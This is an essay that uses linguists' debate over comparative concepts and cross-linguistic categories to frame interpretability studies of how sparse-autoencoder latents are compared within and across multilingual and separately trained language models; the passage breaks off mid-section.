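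Dahl's own research provides an example. He used one questionnaire to compare verb forms across many languages, and found clusters of forms with similar uses. One cluster is the perfect, as in English "has eaten". Lander and Arkadiev (2016) note in *On the right of being a comparative concept* that a perfect may express a result, an experience or "hot news", and that languages vary in these uses. Yet languages overwhelmingly form their perfects with separate words, as English does with "has" and "eaten". These uses don't obviously require separate words, so a linguist who finds a perfect in a new language can predict something about its form that isn't contained in its meanings.

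Haspelmath objects that the English and Spanish Perfects have different conditions of use, so a grammar of either language still needs its own category. He also argues that Dahl could find the clusters only by first choosing questionnaire sentences, which are themselves comparative concepts, and that nobody understands well what holds the clusters together. He says geologists can show that their categories work by finding oil, while theoretical linguists have no comparable applications.

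The lack of a known mechanism is the most serious of these, because without one it is hard to predict when a cluster's properties will stop occurring together. The point about applications is weaker, since linguists can test a category by making predictions about languages outside their sample. Rijkhoff (2021), in a reply also titled *homeostatic property clusters*, argues that cross-linguistic categories can support such inferences if linguists choose a representative sample and state clear membership criteria. A representative sample matters because related or neighbouring languages can resemble each other through inheritance or borrowing.

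### Pronouns at the end of Wooi noun phrases

Linguists can also compare languages without deciding in advance which category a form belongs to. *Against trivializing language description (and comparison)* (Himmelmann 2021) shows this with Wooi, an Austronesian language of Yapen island in Indonesian New Guinea. Wooi speakers can put a pronoun at the end of a noun phrase. In the sentence for "Markus hit John and associates", the object is literally "Jon they". This looks like an associative plural, a form that refers to a person together with their group, and earlier work analysed it that way.

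Other examples don't fit. "Agus you" means "you, Agus" and refers to one person. "Old person they" usually just means "the old people", with no leader and associates. A pronoun can even follow a phrase without a noun, as in "the two who went to Wovay". Himmelmann therefore looked for similar constructions elsewhere and used what he found as a list of things to check in Wooi. Some of the results are:

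| Property of the pronoun in this position | Wooi | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| It can be "I" | No | Yes in Nama (southern Africa) |
| It can combine with another pronoun | No | Yes in Nama |
| It can follow a proper name | Yes | No in Biak, a neighbouring language |
| It can mean "and associates" | Yes | Yes in Ambel, a more distant relative |
| It can mean "some of" a group | No | Yes in Ambel |
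| It can occur with words for unique things, such as the sun | Yes | Yes in Biak |

Himmelmann lists twelve properties in all and describes the list as incomplete. Wooi has seven of them and lacks the other five. He probably wouldn't have thought to check many of them if he had looked only at Wooi, so comparison made the description of Wooi more precise. The table is just as useful where the languages differ, and he doesn't treat Wooi as a copy of Nama or Biak.

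Himmelmann concludes that description and comparison rely on the same kind of evidence. Haspelmath's distinction assumes that linguists define the categories of a language by distribution, meaning the positions in which words and phrases can occur. Himmelmann replies that distribution alone is never enough. In "John thinks that the fish stinks", we can replace "thinks that the fish" with "really" and get the grammatical sentence "John really stinks". But the two strings don't belong to the same class, because the replacement changes who stinks from the fish to John. Linguists have to consult meaning to see that the test has failed, and they also use meaning to compare languages.

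The Wooi evidence also bears on Joseph Greenberg's proposed universal that when demonstratives, numerals and adjectives all follow the noun, they come either in that order or in exactly the reverse. Wooi speakers can put a numeral after the determiner, as in "basket the two", which seems to break the rule. But a numeral in this final position cannot occur with a pronoun, and it mostly introduces a new participant ("a child came") or picks out part of a group ("two of the baskets"). Himmelmann suggests that it works as a determiner and that Greenberg's universal may hold only for numerals that can occur with these pronouns.

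That analysis is reasonable, but anyone can protect a generalisation by excluding the cases that contradict it. Himmelmann acknowledges that the value of his revision depends on whether it also explains exceptions in other languages.

### Comparing many properties

With a table like this, linguists can record the properties and ask which of them tend to occur together, without having to decide whether Wooi "has" an associative plural. Himmelmann describes how Balthasar Bickel and Johanna Nichols do this on a large scale. They annotate databases of constructions from many languages for separate variables and use statistics to find clusters. Erich Round and Greville Corbett defend a related approach, canonical typology, in which linguists measure how constructions with roughly the same function differ along several dimensions.

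Words in different languages can match in part. Johan van der Auwera and Kalyanamalini Sahoo listed 34 properties of English "such" and checked its counterparts in Dutch and Odia, a language of India, for each one. All three words shared only six. Haspelmath objected that these properties play no role in defining the words. Himmelmann answered that grammarians of English use many of them to do just that, which seems right as a description of how linguists work.

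Haspelmath also argues that canonical definitions have no sharp boundaries and so cannot be used to test universal claims. This is less of a problem when linguists test correlations between individual properties, because each property can be clearly present or absent even if the category has no clear boundary. But the analyst still has to choose the properties, and overlapping ones can distort a count. For example, Wooi gets one minus because the final pronoun does not combine with other pronouns and another because it does not occur in all noun phrases. If a lone pronoun counts as a noun phrase, the first fact already implies the second.

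### Are comparative concepts categories after all?

Lander and Arkadiev test Haspelmath's distinction with an unknown language, L. Most languages that put the object before the verb have postpositions, which are like prepositions but follow the noun phrase. L puts the object before the verb, so a linguist would expect it to have postpositions. But "object" is a comparative concept in the generalisation and a category of L's grammar in the description of L. Lander and Arkadiev argue that the inference works only if the two correspond meaningfully, and that comparative concepts must therefore have a firm basis in the categories of particular languages. Reiner goes further and says that comparative concepts are cross-linguistic categories.

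Haspelmath's 2018 paper contains an answer to the problem of L. He distinguishes the rules of a language from facts about it. It is a fact about Swedish that question words move to the left, but the Swedish rule is that Question Words move to the Prefield, the position before the finite verb. Similarly, it can be true that Mandarin speakers normally mention the one who acts before the one affected, even if Randy LaPolla is right that Mandarin grammar has no subject or object. Universals are about facts like these. On this view, we can predict how speakers of L order their words without predicting L's categories.

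In this way Haspelmath can allow more prediction than Spike's summary of his position suggests. But the distinction between facts and rules does not explain why a pattern should extend to L. Linguists still need a cause for that, such as the functional pressures that Dryer and others propose.

In his other reply, Haspelmath accepts that the Russian Dative can instantiate a general dative despite its additional uses. He says the real difference is that linguists define a language's categories by distribution, and comparative concepts by meaning and general formal properties. In Latin, for example, case and agreement define the Subject. In English, the verb in "There are two unicorns in the garden" agrees with "unicorns", but "there" counts as a Subject because it behaves like one in "I believe there to be two unicorns in the garden". The Latin and English Subjects are similar in meaning, but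 the criteria that define them have little in common.

He concedes that for some terms, such as "plural" and "future tense", the two kinds of definition hardly differ. Even then, they can classify the same word differently. German *Sie*, for example, means "you" but takes a Third Person verb.

Reiner replies that two sets can share a property no matter how linguists arrived at them. She imagines a class of Hawaiian words that linguists identify by how often they follow the particle *ua*. If all its members turn out to denote events, the class has the property that defines a comparative concept of "verb". She also likens Haspelmath's view to treating a comparative concept as a yardstick, which is a different kind of thing from whatever it measures. She thinks the concept is more like the height. Something 100 metres tall in the mountains and something 100 metres tall in the lowlands really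 do share a property.

But as with the Spanish and Lezgian Futures, the shared property doesn't tell us what else the two have in common.

### Four questions for a claimed match between models

By analogy, this debate suggests four questions to ask when researchers claim that two AI models share a feature.

The criterion for comparing two models should be independent of either model's own units. Haspelmath says it makes no sense to ask whether Warlpiri, an Australian language, has the Latin Accusative, because Latin constructions define that category. Asking whether one model has latent 4,102 of another model's dictionary is equally unhelpful. Researchers can instead ask whether both models' activations distinguish French from English text, because people can identify French without looking inside either model.

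A comparison can give different answers under different reasonable criteria. Salish words look alike when classified by whether they can be predicates, but they differ in whether they have imperfective forms. Similarly, two latents might fire on the same tokens but have different effects when researchers steer with their directions. Reporting where the latents agree is then more accurate than calling them the same feature.

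The method used to compare models can itself build in a match. A search through thousands of latents will turn up a fairly good partner even by chance, so Wang and colleagues compared their results with a random dictionary. Kim and colleagues kept only models that a linear map already fit, which can also build in a match. Researchers also need to test a transfer map on texts they did not use to fit it.

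*Does the match predict anything about a model that nobody has examined yet?* The new model should not be closely related to the ones already compared, because two fine-tuned versions of one model, like dialects of one language, may have inherited their similarities. The prediction should also go beyond the criterion used to make the match, as when linguists expect a perfect to consist of separate words. For example, researchers who have matched refusal latents in several models by what makes them fire could predict how steering with the matching latent in a separately trained model will change its answers, and then test the prediction.

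## Grammatical categories inside language models

Some researchers have looked for linguists' grammatical categories, such as number, gender and tense, inside multilingual models. These models process all their languages through the same layers, so two languages can use the same latent. That latent may still function differently in each language, and how researchers label the text affects what they can find.

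### Number, gender and tense in Llama and Aya

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. They took sentences in those 23 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts annotated with each word's grammatical properties. For each language and property, they fitted a separate probe to predict the property from the model's activations at layer 16.

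They also trained an SAE for each model on 250 million tokens of mostly English text and worked out which latents each probe depended on. Changing the latents one at a time and rerunning the model would have taken too long, so they estimated each latent's effect by multiplying the change in its activation by the slope of the probe's score. If the score rises by 0.5 per unit of activation and the activation changes by 4, the estimated effect is 2. The slope can vary as the activation changes, so they measured it at ten points.

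A few latents produced most of the effect. For each language and property, Brinkmann and colleagues listed the 32 most influential latents and compared the lists across languages. The overlap, which is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on either, reached 50%, or about 21 shared latents for two languages. Latent 22860 was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that inflect for it. The overlap between languages was about as high in Llama as in Aya, even though Llama was trained mostly on English.

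Next they ablated latents, which means removing their contribution, and tested the probes again. Ablating every latent that was on the lists of at least two languages reduced the performance of Llama's probes to 61% on average, which is close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these latents reduced it to 64%. Some decline was inevitable because they had chosen the latents for their influence on these probes, but it is more informative that the most widely shared quarter accounted for nearly all of the decline.

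The researchers also tested whether the latents affect what the model writes. While the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish, they set one shared latent to a multiple of its highest normal activation, for example to turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense translation. Changing one latent was often enough and rarely affected other grammatical properties, but it often failed for some properties, and the researchers had to adjust the strength for particular properties and languages. Some latents with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on the model's output.

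### Where the labels come from

These results depend on what "gender" and "number" mean in the annotations. *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020) describes a universal inventory of categories that allows extensions for individual languages when necessary. Brinkmann and colleagues say their labels follow UniMorph, a related scheme. In *A Language-Independent Feature Schema for Inflectional Morphology* (2015), Sylak-Glassman, Kirov and colleagues based that scheme on Haspelmath's 2010 paper. They defined its labels by meaning and gave them "a status akin to" that of his comparative concepts. *UniMorph 4.0* (2022) describes the scheme as an attempt to balance comparative concepts against the descriptive categories of individual languages.

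Labels of this kind can make an argument for shared categories circular. Suppose a model used completely separate latents for English plurals and Turkish plurals. A probe fitted on each language would still work, because the annotators marked whichever forms mean "more than one" in that language. Successful probes in 23 languages would then show that the model has information about 23 sets of forms that match one definition, but not that it has one category.

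Brinkmann and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this problem. They trained their SAEs without labels, and the annotations don't force a French probe and a Hebrew probe to depend on the same latent. But the labels determined which lists the researchers compared, and the same probes were used to judge the translations. If the model's own units don't match the labels, this method would hardly reveal it. For example, masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6% of their latents, compared with an average of 13.9% for all pairs of properties. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this overlap to words such as French *il* ("he"), which mark both at once. That is plausible, but the model might have units for such combinations and none for "masculine" alone.

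Sentence length is another possible cause of overlap. The researchers summed the activations of all the tokens in a sentence before fitting a probe. Longer sentences have larger sums and are more likely to contain a plural noun or a past-tense verb, so a latent that is active on most tokens could help many probes in many languages. The translation experiment is evidence against this explanation, but only for the one latent per property that it used.

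Gender produced the most striking result, but it is also the property with the weakest common definition. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues left their list of genders open because gender categories "rarely map neatly across languages". Latent 22860 might represent grammatical gender in general, or something narrower that many of these languages share, such as words for men and women.

Annotators also apply the labels inconsistently. *Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology* (McCarthy, Silfverberg and colleagues, 2018) examines the same release of Universal Dependencies that Brinkmann and colleagues used. The word *refrescante* ("refreshing") has a single form for both genders in Spanish and Portuguese, but only the Portuguese annotators marked it as masculine, to agree with its noun. Spanish *vas* ("you go") is labeled feminine plural because it ends like many feminine plural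 nouns. When McCarthy and colleagues converted the labels into UniMorph's, they recovered on average only 64% of the labels in UniMorph's own data. Such errors probably weaken probes more often than they create shared latents, but they show that annotators can apply the same label by different criteria. *Comparative Concepts or Descriptive Categories* applies Haspelmath's distinction to this problem and measures how sound it is to use the same case names across languages in Universal Dependencies.

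### Swapping number and gender between languages

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, did without annotated text and measured how an intervention changes the model's next word. They wrote pairs of sentence openings that differ in one respect:

| Construction | Openings | Expected next word | Languages |
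|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | "The man near the cabinet" / "The men near the cabinet" | "is" / "are" | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | "James lied because" / "Mary lied because" | "he" / "she" | 13 |
| Missing object | "I know that she saw" / "I know what she saw" | "the" / full stop | 7 |

In the last pair, "what" already stands for the thing she saw, so the sentence can end after the verb. The study covers fifteen languages and four models, two of them designed for many languages.

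The researchers ran a model on both openings and saved the activations b and s from the same position. They then searched for a direction a, of length 1, that made the model switch to the other next word when they replaced b with

b + (s·a − b·a)a

This moves b along a until b and s have the same score in that direction, and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged. For example, if a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (2, 1) and s = (3, 4), the scores are 2 for b and 5 for s, so the activation b moves three units along a to (3.8, 3.4).

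Boguraev and colleagues fitted a direction on sentences from one language and applied it unchanged to sentences from another. If the English direction also switches Bulgarian verbs from singular to plural, the model relies at least partly on the same direction in both languages. In all four models and all three constructions, directions worked across languages significantly better than in two controls. In one control, the words to be switched were unrelated to the grammar ("dog" and "give"), and in the other, the direction came from a different construction.

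The researchers also checked whether the directions depended on the particular words in the sentences. They fitted directions for number agreement on "is" and "are" and tested them on "has" and "have", and these directions still transferred better than both controls. A similar test for the missing object mostly showed no significant advantage over the unrelated words, possibly because only seven languages were available.

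Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar syntax at all nine combinations of construction and word position that the researchers analysed. The measure of similarity draws on the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a database that Dryer and Haspelmath edited, so it is built from typologists' comparisons. Belonging to the same language family made less of a difference, and it made no detectable difference for the missing object. Languages that resemble many of the others tended to give and receive the most transfer, although this result rests on only 7 to 13 languages per construction.

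Boguraev and colleagues argue that this gradient is evidence that their directions do more than link words with their translations. This argument is weak because similar languages also share more tokens and more words of common origin, which could make translations easier to link. The test with "has" and "have" is better evidence, as is the transfer they found between languages with different scripts.

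A swap, unlike a probe, shows that the model uses a direction in both languages. The test could also have failed, since the English sentences don't guarantee an effect in Bulgarian. But someone still has to decide which sentences belong together. "Gender" here means the choice between "he" and "she" after a name, so the study can include Chinese, whose nouns have no grammatical gender. Brinkmann and colleagues used the same word for a property that languages mark by inflection. A direction that represents whether a person is male or female could pass the pronoun test and still be unrelated to why the French word for "table" is feminine.

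Number raises a similar complication in Arabic, which Boguraev and colleagues did not test but which they point out has a dual for two things as well as a singular and a plural. An English number direction might switch Arabic verbs from singular to plural, but the test would not reveal how the model handles the dual. The plurals also differ, because the Arabic plural contrasts with the dual, while the English plural covers two things as well as three. A successful swap would therefore show that the two languages share a contrast, but not that they have the same number system.

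### Latents for a single language

Models also have latents that fire largely on one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports 540 such latents among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. The search used only the language of each text, not grammatical labels. A latent qualified if it fired on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in one language, and if its firing rate in every other language was less than half its highest rate.

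When the researchers suppressed the latents for one language, the model got worse at predicting text in that language, but its predictions in most other languages changed relatively little. English was an exception, perhaps because English dominates the training data and its latents are more specialised. Strengthening a language's latents could make the model write in that language, though often less coherently.

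This does not contradict Brinkmann and colleagues, because one model can have both kinds of latent and the two studies selected for different things. A latent for a rare verb form would seldom fire on 10% of tokens, so Andrylie and colleagues would have missed it even if it occurred in only one language. Sharing also varied with depth in Llama 3.2 1B, where latents shared by nine or more of the 15 languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers, and language-specific ones in the middle and late layers. Brinkmann and colleagues examined only a middle layer and might have found less sharing in later layers.

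Language specificity is also a matter of degree. Under these rules, a latent that fires on 20% of Turkish tokens and 9% of French tokens counts as Turkish. One of the Turkish latents responds to verb endings common in Romance languages, and one of the Japanese latents responds strongly to parts of Bulgarian words.

### Shared latents that are not interchangeable

Even when a latent fires in two languages, its activation in one may not be a good substitute for its activation in the other. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They gave five models the same school mathematics problems in six languages and kept only the problems that a model had solved in all six. For pairs of languages, they took the latents active in both, replaced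 their activations in one language with those from the other, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

In Gemma-3-4B, 87 to 96% of the active latents were the same in both languages, depending on the layer. Yet swapping their activations changed the most likely next token in 18 to 63% of cases. The overlap also depended little on the specific problem. At the layer where Bogdanov and Huang checked this, activations from a different problem disrupted the predictions no more than activations from the same problem in another language. In Llama-3.2-3B, only 4 to 6% of the active latents were the same in both languages.

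The researchers then trained a second kind of SAE with an extra objective that rewards similar latent activations for the same problem in different languages. The activations became more similar across languages at nearly every layer of every model, but this did not reliably make the latents interchangeable. The disruption per swapped latent fell at all 25 layers tested in two Qwen models, at 14 of 37 layers in Llama and Phi, and at none of the 16 in Gemma.

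This is good evidence that overlap does not prove a shared role, but it is not directly about number or gender. The most consistently shared latents marked things like the ends of sentences and the words that introduce an answer. Besides counting overlaps, Brinkmann and colleagues changed translations by steering with shared latents.

### Models trained on one language each

Each of these studies compares languages within a single model. Training on many languages at once may favour shared latents simply because they save parameters, so the results do not show that separately trained models would develop the same ones. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"*, proposed testing this more directly by training SAEs on models that had each learned a single language and matching the latents by how their activations correlate.

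A follow-up, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026), used a different method to compare small models with separate vocabularies and training texts. In the main analysis, English made up at most 0.1% of the non-English models' training text. The researchers used translated sentences to fit a rotation from the English model's activations to another model's. They then ran the English model on a sentence such as "The capital of France is", rotated the activation at "France", and inserted it into the other model in place of a different country's activation.

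Across five target languages, this made the capital of the inserted country more likely in 66 to 85% of cases. Inserting the target model's own activation for that country did so in 76 to 98% of cases, and inserting random vectors did so in about 50%. The researchers describe the result as flipping the prediction, but their measure counts any increase in the right capital's probability, even if another city remains more likely. They also chose the starting layer separately for each language to get the best results. Even so, the rotation evidently carries some usable information between models that shared no training, even though the researchers had not fitted it on this task.

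The similarity between these models' activations also fell as the syntactic distance between their languages grew. Since the models have separate vocabularies, shared tokens cannot explain this trend, and they may not fully explain the one that Boguraev and colleagues found. But this experiment concerns whole activations and facts about the world, so it does not show whether separately trained English and Turkish models would each develop a latent for plurals, or whether the two latents would have the same function.

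## Matching the latents of separately trained sparse autoencoders

To compare the latents of two models, researchers usually train an SAE on each model and look for latents that correspond. If a latent has no counterpart, the models may differ, or only the SAEs may differ. Researchers can find out how much SAEs differ by training two on the same model.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched the latents of two SAEs trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents. The two had the same training data and differed only in the random seed, which determines an SAE's initial weights. About 30% of the latents in one SAE had a close counterpart in the other.

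Because the order of latents is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent a different partner so that the average similarity is as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They ran the algorithm once on the latents' encoder vectors, which determine when the latents fire, and once on the latents' directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both runs and both cosines were at least 0.7. Most pairs were either very similar or hardly similar, so the exact threshold probably matters little.

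Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M and found that they had 42% of their latents in common. After seven more were trained, an average of about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent the algorithm matched it with fires on fragments of longer words. By contrast, both dictionaries had a latent for adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes". Shared latents were easier to interpret on average, but an SAE can evidently miss an interpretable latent just because of its starting weights.

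Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with a sparsity penalty. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap, but they used smaller dictionaries and a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose also learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, started from the same seed. They think another team's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers with that collection probably depended on the common seed.

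More training data makes latents more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the proportion of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9%. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's next-word predictions almost as well as the reference did. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that another SAE would find the same latents.

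These percentages may be too high. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs from another SAE type, and in two of them the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different weights, so they probably shared a seed.

### Why no dictionary is the right one

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a "canonical" set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its units don't break down into smaller ones).

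"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, by inserting latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some latents improved the reconstruction, which shows that the smaller SAEs were incomplete because they lacked the information those latents carried. Others made it worse, because the smaller SAE already had that information and now counted it twice.

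But larger dictionaries have a different problem, because their latents can stand for combinations of simpler features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination and describe the blue square with a single active latent. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the larger dictionary, although that dictionary contains no additional information. To look for such combinations in real dictionaries, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents. It broke a latent for Einstein down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task and leave open whether canonical units exist.

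Two grammars of one language can differ in much the same way. The linguists who disagreed about the Tagalog subject mostly agreed about which sentences are acceptable, and two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations about equally well with different latents. The parallel is imperfect because linguists give reasons for their categories, while latents can differ just because the SAEs started from different random seeds. Still, a latent is more like a category in one particular grammar than a category of the language itself. When researchers compare two models through one SAE each, some of the differences they find will come from the SAEs rather than the models.

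Some of the disagreement between seeds may be superficial. Ghosh and colleagues cite a June 2026 paper in which Gleb Gerasimov and others found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces each time. Two SAEs could describe the same plane with different pairs of perpendicular directions, so that none of their latents would match but each pair would cover the same information.

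### Three criteria for a match

Paulo and Belrose compared the latents' own vectors. Researchers can also ask whether two latents fire on the same inputs, or whether they have the same effect on what the model does. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a similarity of each kind between a latent j in one dictionary and a latent k in another. Let h be a latent's activation on an input, d its direction, scaled to length 1, and mean(…) an average over inputs:

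- **Direction:** dⱼ · dₖ
- **Activation:** mean(hⱼhₖ) / √(mean(hⱼ²) × mean(hₖ²))
- **Effect:** mean(eⱼ · eₖ) / √(mean(|eⱼ|²) × mean(|eₖ|²))

In the last formula, e is the change in the model's output when researchers subtract the latent's contribution, h times d, from the activation. Each similarity is 1 for a perfect match.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that direction similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, even if the SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Suppose a model's activations all lie along one direction and differ only in strength. Two latents with this direction can reproduce them exactly if one fires at strengths up to 2 and the other at strengths above 2. Their direction similarity is 1, but they never fire together, so their activation similarity is 0.

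Two latents can also have similar activations but different directions. Suppose every activation the autoencoder reconstructs is a multiple of (1, 1), such as (3, 3). Latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce (3, 3) exactly if both fire with strength 3. They always fire together, so their activation similarity is 1, but their directions are perpendicular.

A latent's effect depends on how the later layers transform its direction. If the output changes in proportion to the activation, the effect similarity is the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions after that transformation. This cosine can be very different from the original one. For example, the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the later layers ignore the first coordinate, only 0.1 and −0.1 remain, and the latents have opposite effects. Real models are not linear,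 so the formula is an approximation that works best for small contributions, but it shows that two almost parallel directions may steer a model differently.

The coordinates of different models do not correspond, so most comparisons between models start with the activation criterion. Researchers should choose their criterion before they see the results. Otherwise, they can be accused of opportunism, as Croft accused linguists.

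### When one latent corresponds to two

A latent in one dictionary may correspond to several in another. Leask and colleagues describe an example from earlier work, in which a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, this latent split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 on four texts. In a second dictionary, one latent fires with strength 1 on three of these texts, and another does so on the fourth. Suvorikova and colleagues call a latent's average squared activation its energy, so the original latent's energy divides 75/25 between the other two. Its activation similarities to them are

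3 / √(4 × 3) = 0.87 and 1 / √(4 × 1) = 0.5.

In a clean split like this one, the similarity is always the square root of the share of the energy. One-to-one matching pairs the original latent with the first of the two and discards the second, which is also a real counterpart because it has the same direction and fires only where the original does. A strict threshold can exclude every counterpart. If the energy divides equally among three latents, each has a similarity of 0.58, and a researcher who requires 0.7 will conclude that the original has no counterpart.

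Absorption is a related problem. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". Both may fire on "lion" in one dictionary, while in a second dictionary only the "lion" latent may fire because it has taken over the general latent's contribution on that word. If 20% of the general latent's energy moves this way, the first dictionary's general latent has an activation similarity of √0.8 ≈ 0.89 to the second's general latent and √0.2 ≈ 0.45 to the second's "lion" latent.

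The two "lion" latents fire on the same words and can have an activation similarity of 1. But their directions differ, because one also represents "starts with L". If "lion" and "starts with L" contribute equally to that latent, the cosine similarity of the directions is only 0.71.

### Dividing a match with optimal transport

Suvorikova and colleagues handle these cases with optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. The material here is energy. Each latent holds a share of its dictionary's total energy, and a plan P specifies how much of latent j's share goes to latent k. Every latent in the first dictionary must send out exactly its share, and every latent in the second must receive exactly its own. The cost of moving one unit from j to k is

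cⱼₖ = 2 − 2 × (activation similarity of j and k),

which is 0 for a perfect match and 2 for latents that never fire together. The method looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, the sum of all Pⱼₖcⱼₖ. Suvorikova and colleagues add a term that favours spreading energy over several partners, partly because it guarantees a single best plan.

In the 75/25 example, the plan keeps both counterparts, sending 75% of the original latent's energy to one and 25% to the other. The total cost is 0.75 × 0.27 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.45, so the dictionaries still count as different. In the absorption example, without the spreading term, the plan sends 20% of the general latent's energy to the "lion" latent.

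Suvorikova and colleagues tried the method on SAEs trained with different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories. On stories about families, a latent whose top words were "mom", "dad" and "my" sent 98.75% of its energy to a latent in another dictionary with the same top words. But this energy made up only 54.76% of what the second latent received, so nearly half of the second latent matches something else. A yes-or-no answer to whether the two latents match would hide this asymmetry. Haspelmath described the relation between comparative concepts and the categories of particular languages as many-to-many, as it also seems to be for latents in two dictionaries.

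The result also depends on the text. The TinyStories dictionaries differed about 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals, and all 190 pairs of the 20 SAEs differed more on the family stories. Larger models did not show this pattern consistently. In those models, latents that together held only about 10% of the energy accounted for 28 to 40% of the total cost, so the dictionaries differ disproportionately in latents that are weak or rarely active.

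One weakness of the method is that each latent can receive only a fixed share of the energy. If a latent's best match has already received its full share, some energy has to go to a worse match, which may suggest a correspondence that doesn't exist. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that the fractions do not prove that two latents have the same meaning or effect. They compared only SAEs trained on the same model, although the activation costs could be computed for any two models that split text into the same tokens.

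### A transformer and Mamba

Wang and colleagues compared different models and measured how much of the mismatch was due to the SAEs. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a transformer, and each of the 24 layers of Mamba-130M. On average, a Pythia latent's highest correlation with any Mamba latent was 0.681.

A perfect score of 1 is not a realistic standard, given how much SAEs depend on the seed. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a second set of SAEs for the same Pythia model, and with SAEs for another Pythia model that had a different seed. They also varied the SAEs and the size of the models:

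| Setting | Pythia and Mamba | Two Pythia models | Two sets of SAEs for one Pythia model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

In the main experiment, the average falls 0.194 short of 1 even when both SAEs are trained on the same model. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.044 more. These differences between averages don't strictly separate the causes, but the pattern is similar in the other rows. Most of the apparent difference between Pythia and Mamba would also appear between two SAEs trained on Pythia alone.

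The 0.806 is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that only 42% of latents were shared on the same model, because the two studies measured agreement differently. Wang and colleagues averaged correlations, allowed several latents to share the same match and searched every layer. Paulo and Belrose counted the latents that passed a threshold in a one-to-one matching within one layer. They also used TopK SAEs, which agree less in the table too.

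Pythia and Mamba also had the same tokenizer and training text, so comparing them is a good test of the effect of architecture but a weak test of whether models with different training would learn the same latents. The average depends on which model's latents the search starts from. It was 0.74 when the search started from Mamba's. For Pythia and RWKV, a third architecture, it was 0.61 in one direction and 0.49 in the other.

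Simple latents matched best. More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a Mamba partner with a correlation above 0.95. Most of these close matches were between latents for single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the latents' complexity, and the more complex ones had lower correlations.

However, a low correlation is hard to interpret, because two latents can respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most strongly. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any latent specific to one architecture. The method is therefore least informative about complex properties, which probably include those that matter for safety, such as deception.

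### Whether matched latents are arranged alike

Lan and colleagues accept that two SAEs may learn different latents, but propose that the latents that do correspond have similar positions relative to one another. To test this, they paired each latent with the one in the other model whose activations correlated best with its own, then compared the directions of the paired latents in two ways.

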